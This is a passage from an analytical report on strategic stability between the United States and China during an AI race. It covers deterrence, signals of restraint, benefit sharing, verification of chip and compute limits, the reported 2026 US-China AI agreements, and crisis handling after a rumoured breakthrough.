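| Protect | Defences, concealment and spare capacity make the attack likely to fail | The defender pays in advance to protect everything, and the attacker needs only one gap |
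| Threaten | Retaliation would cost more than the attack is worth | The attacker may not believe the threat, or may expect to stay anonymous |
| Reassure | Openness and shared benefits make peace more attractive | The rival may doubt that the benefits will last |

Protection deters attackers only if they would lose a lot by trying. A general who expects to lose a thousand soldiers will not order an attack with a 1 percent chance of success, but a hacker who would lose almost nothing might well try one with the same odds.

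Some of these measures undermine one another. Hidden data centres are safer from attack but look more suspicious, and a well-protected state can't also reassure its rivals by being vulnerable. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also give it better tools for an attack. Mueller therefore favours measures without these side effects. For example, spare capacity threatens nobody, and the ability to trace an attack to its source strengthens deterrence without making anyone less secure.

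Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly. Foreign officials look for evidence that fits what they already suspect, and they trust actions more than words. A government racing hard will struggle to reassure anyone, but slowing down may not improve its image much.

### Signals of restraint

A leader about to gain a decisive strategic advantage has to convince its rivals that it will not exploit that advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* models the problem as a game. The leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not start one, the leader gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

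Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war. An aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing by doing so. The rival would lose 100 if the leader exploited its advantage. Without a signal of which type the leader is, the rival should fight if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the leader is aggressive.

The leader might try to prove its good intentions with an immediate sacrifice, such as scrapping some of its weapons. A restrained leader would sacrifice up to 20, because avoiding a war saves it that much. An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 120, because it also expects to gain 100 later. It will therefore match any sacrifice a restrained leader is willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from it.

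A penalty works better if it applies only when the leader breaks its word. If the penalty is 50, an aggressive leader still gains 50 by breaking its word. A penalty of 100 or more removes that gain, so the rival is safe whichever kind of leader it faces.

A penalty that large is hard to find. A damaged reputation matters little to a state that no longer needs anybody's goodwill, and its voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy. A financial penalty could also be too small. If AI made the leader's economy ten times larger, a deposit worth a tenth of its output today would be only 1 percent of its output later.

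*Demonstrating Restraint* considers having the United States keep many of its AI chips, as a deposit, in a country it doesn't control. The United States would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise of restraint. If the United States became powerful enough, it could try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its own rival at the same time. Another idea is to build weapons that cannot fire until their sensors detect an enemy attack. Rivals would have to be confident that nobody could fool the sensors and that the leading country had no ordinary weapons hidden elsewhere. Both ideas are very far from current policy.

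A change of government can also undo a promise. If each new administration had a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one of the next three was. Congress could make exploitation harder by requiring its approval for a first strike, but the law would need to cover short attacks. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations expected to last more than a week, and a disabling cyberattack might be over in hours.

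Weaker signals can still be useful, because a real rival would not be sure that the lead was decisive. Suppose it sees an 80 percent chance that the lead will be decisive and a 30 percent chance that the leader is aggressive. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24, so it prefers a war in which it expects to lose 20. If a few years of diplomacy and greater openness reduced its suspicion from 30 to 24 percent, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 19.2, and it would wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes this kind of uncertainty as more realistic than a rival that is certain what will happen to it.

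### Making second place bearable

Rivals would also have less reason to race or attack if the winner shared the prize. In RAND's model of the race, first place was worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that accelerated added 16 to its expected prize. If the winner gave 20 to the runner-up, the total prize would stay the same, but first place would be worth 80 and second place 40. This would halve the gap between them, so accelerating would add only 8.

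If accelerating also brought an extra danger worth 10, the deal would be enough to make mutual caution stable, but only if the countries trusted it. If they thought there was less than a 75 percent chance that the winner would pay, accelerating would still add more than 10. That would outweigh the extra danger, and mutual caution would no longer be stable.

The winner will be tempted to withhold the benefits it promised its rival. Mueller suggests that benefits work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, which in practice means starting before anyone has won. For instance, American and Chinese companies could exchange technology or develop some systems together. American policy has mostly done the opposite, using export controls meant to keep China behind.

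The terms for sharing AI's benefits matter as much as the amount shared. Under the plan Amodei described in 2024, adversaries would receive benefits in return for giving up competition with democracies, which the Chinese Communist Party would probably regard as losing. Even a large share of the wealth would not protect a country from a winner that later decided to use force, so sharing would have to come with some of the restraints on military power described above.

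### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Inspectors can count missile silos without learning much else about a country. But civilian and military AI are often the same software on the same chips, so inspectors checking a ban would need extensive access to the other side's companies and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

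They propose making military AI look different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce these standards. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, help with the cost of complying, and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. Such a group does not need every country to join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, coordinates export controls among the countries that sell nuclear materials.

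The plan would be most useful to a government that wanted to know whether its rival's drones or missile launchers relied on advanced AI. It would help less with rumours of a breakthrough, because the feared system would probably be a general-purpose one doing research in a company's own data centre, and a watermark on military software would reveal nothing about it. Cartel members would also be tempted to cheat secretly or to write standards that mainly kept out new competitors.

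### Verified limits on development

If the two countries agreed to limit AI development itself, each would want proof that the other was complying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a treaty without verification toothless, since each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The history of arms control mostly supports this. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

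The easiest things to verify are physical. MIRI would limit the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, long before anyone automated AI research. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Several tools could help inspectors keep track of chips:

- Licences could record who owns each chip and every later sale.
- Tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips are still where their owner says they are.
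- A chip could time signals from several known places to work out its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to show which country it is in.

None of these tools shows what the chips are doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using an AI inspector to examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied with the agreement. They call this idea speculative, and each side would want to know who had trained the inspector.

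*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why even good inspections might not reassure a rival. The rival has to believe both that the systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. To rule out a secret data centre, inspectors would need to account for large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

Inspections also have to be fast. If inspectors visited a random tenth of all sites each month, they would have a 72 percent chance of reaching a particular site within a year, but only a 19 percent chance within two months. That schedule might be enough to enforce a limit on building data centres. To catch an intelligence explosion that took two months, inspectors would need equipment that monitored every large site all the time.

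Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not accept such intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. It might, but the superpowers admitted missile inspectors without first threatening to sabotage each other's factories.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Mueller recommended in September 2025 that the United States and China begin talks about reducing the risks from AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

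Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this. (SI is short for "super intelligence".)

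| Point | Basis for it |
| --- | --- |
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | American announcement after the September summit |
| Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks about the Shenzhen talks, without details |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account of the Shenzhen talks |
| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, with nothing in the written statements |

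One side's oral account is weak evidence of a commitment, because the other side can later say it understood the conversation differently. The governments have put a related promise in writing before. The White House's account of a November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi said that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even a firm promise to keep AI under human control would not reassure a government that fears domination by a rival whose AI does exactly what its leaders tell it to do, though it might reassure one that fears a runaway system. None of the four points, as reported, limits what either country may build or lets either check what the other is building.

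### The first 48 hours after a rumour

Suppose an intelligence service reports that a foreign laboratory's AI is now designing its own successors. In the earlier example, one such report raised the probability of a breakthrough from 2 to 14 percent. By then it is too late to negotiate a treaty, set up a deposit of chips or agree on how to share the prize. A government could sabotage the project at once, but the project would probably have made no breakthrough.

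A rival's denial over the incident channel would, alone, be weak evidence that it had not made a breakthrough. If a laboratory with a breakthrough would deny it 95 percent of the time, and one without a breakthrough would always deny it, a denial should lower the estimated probability of a breakthrough only from 14 to 13.4 percent. The channel would be more useful for explaining unusual military movements, or for finding out whether the other side had lost control of a system and wanted help.

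Asking to inspect the laboratory could make an attack more likely. A government with nothing to hide might still refuse, to protect its commercial and military secrets. Suppose it would refuse 30 percent of the time, and a government hiding a breakthrough 90 percent of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of a breakthrough from 14 to 33 percent, just above the 30 percent at which the state in the example would attack. If monitoring equipment were already running at every large site, nobody would have to ask. A normal reading from equipment as reliable as the original source would reduce the probability to 3.5 percent.

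Continuous monitoring would therefore help most in the first two days, but the United States and China have not announced any. They do have the incident channel, but its value depends on whether someone with authority answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two governments could reduce the risk of a call going unanswered by using the channel regularly for minor incidents.

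Each government can also prepare alone. Smith and colleagues found that the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game wanted three things in place before a crisis: a way to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. The plan could require officials to spend the first 48 hours tracing a rumour of a breakthrough to its source before considering an attack. Even if the rumour were true and the rival needed only two months to reach superintelligence, the delay would use up about 3 percent of the time left.
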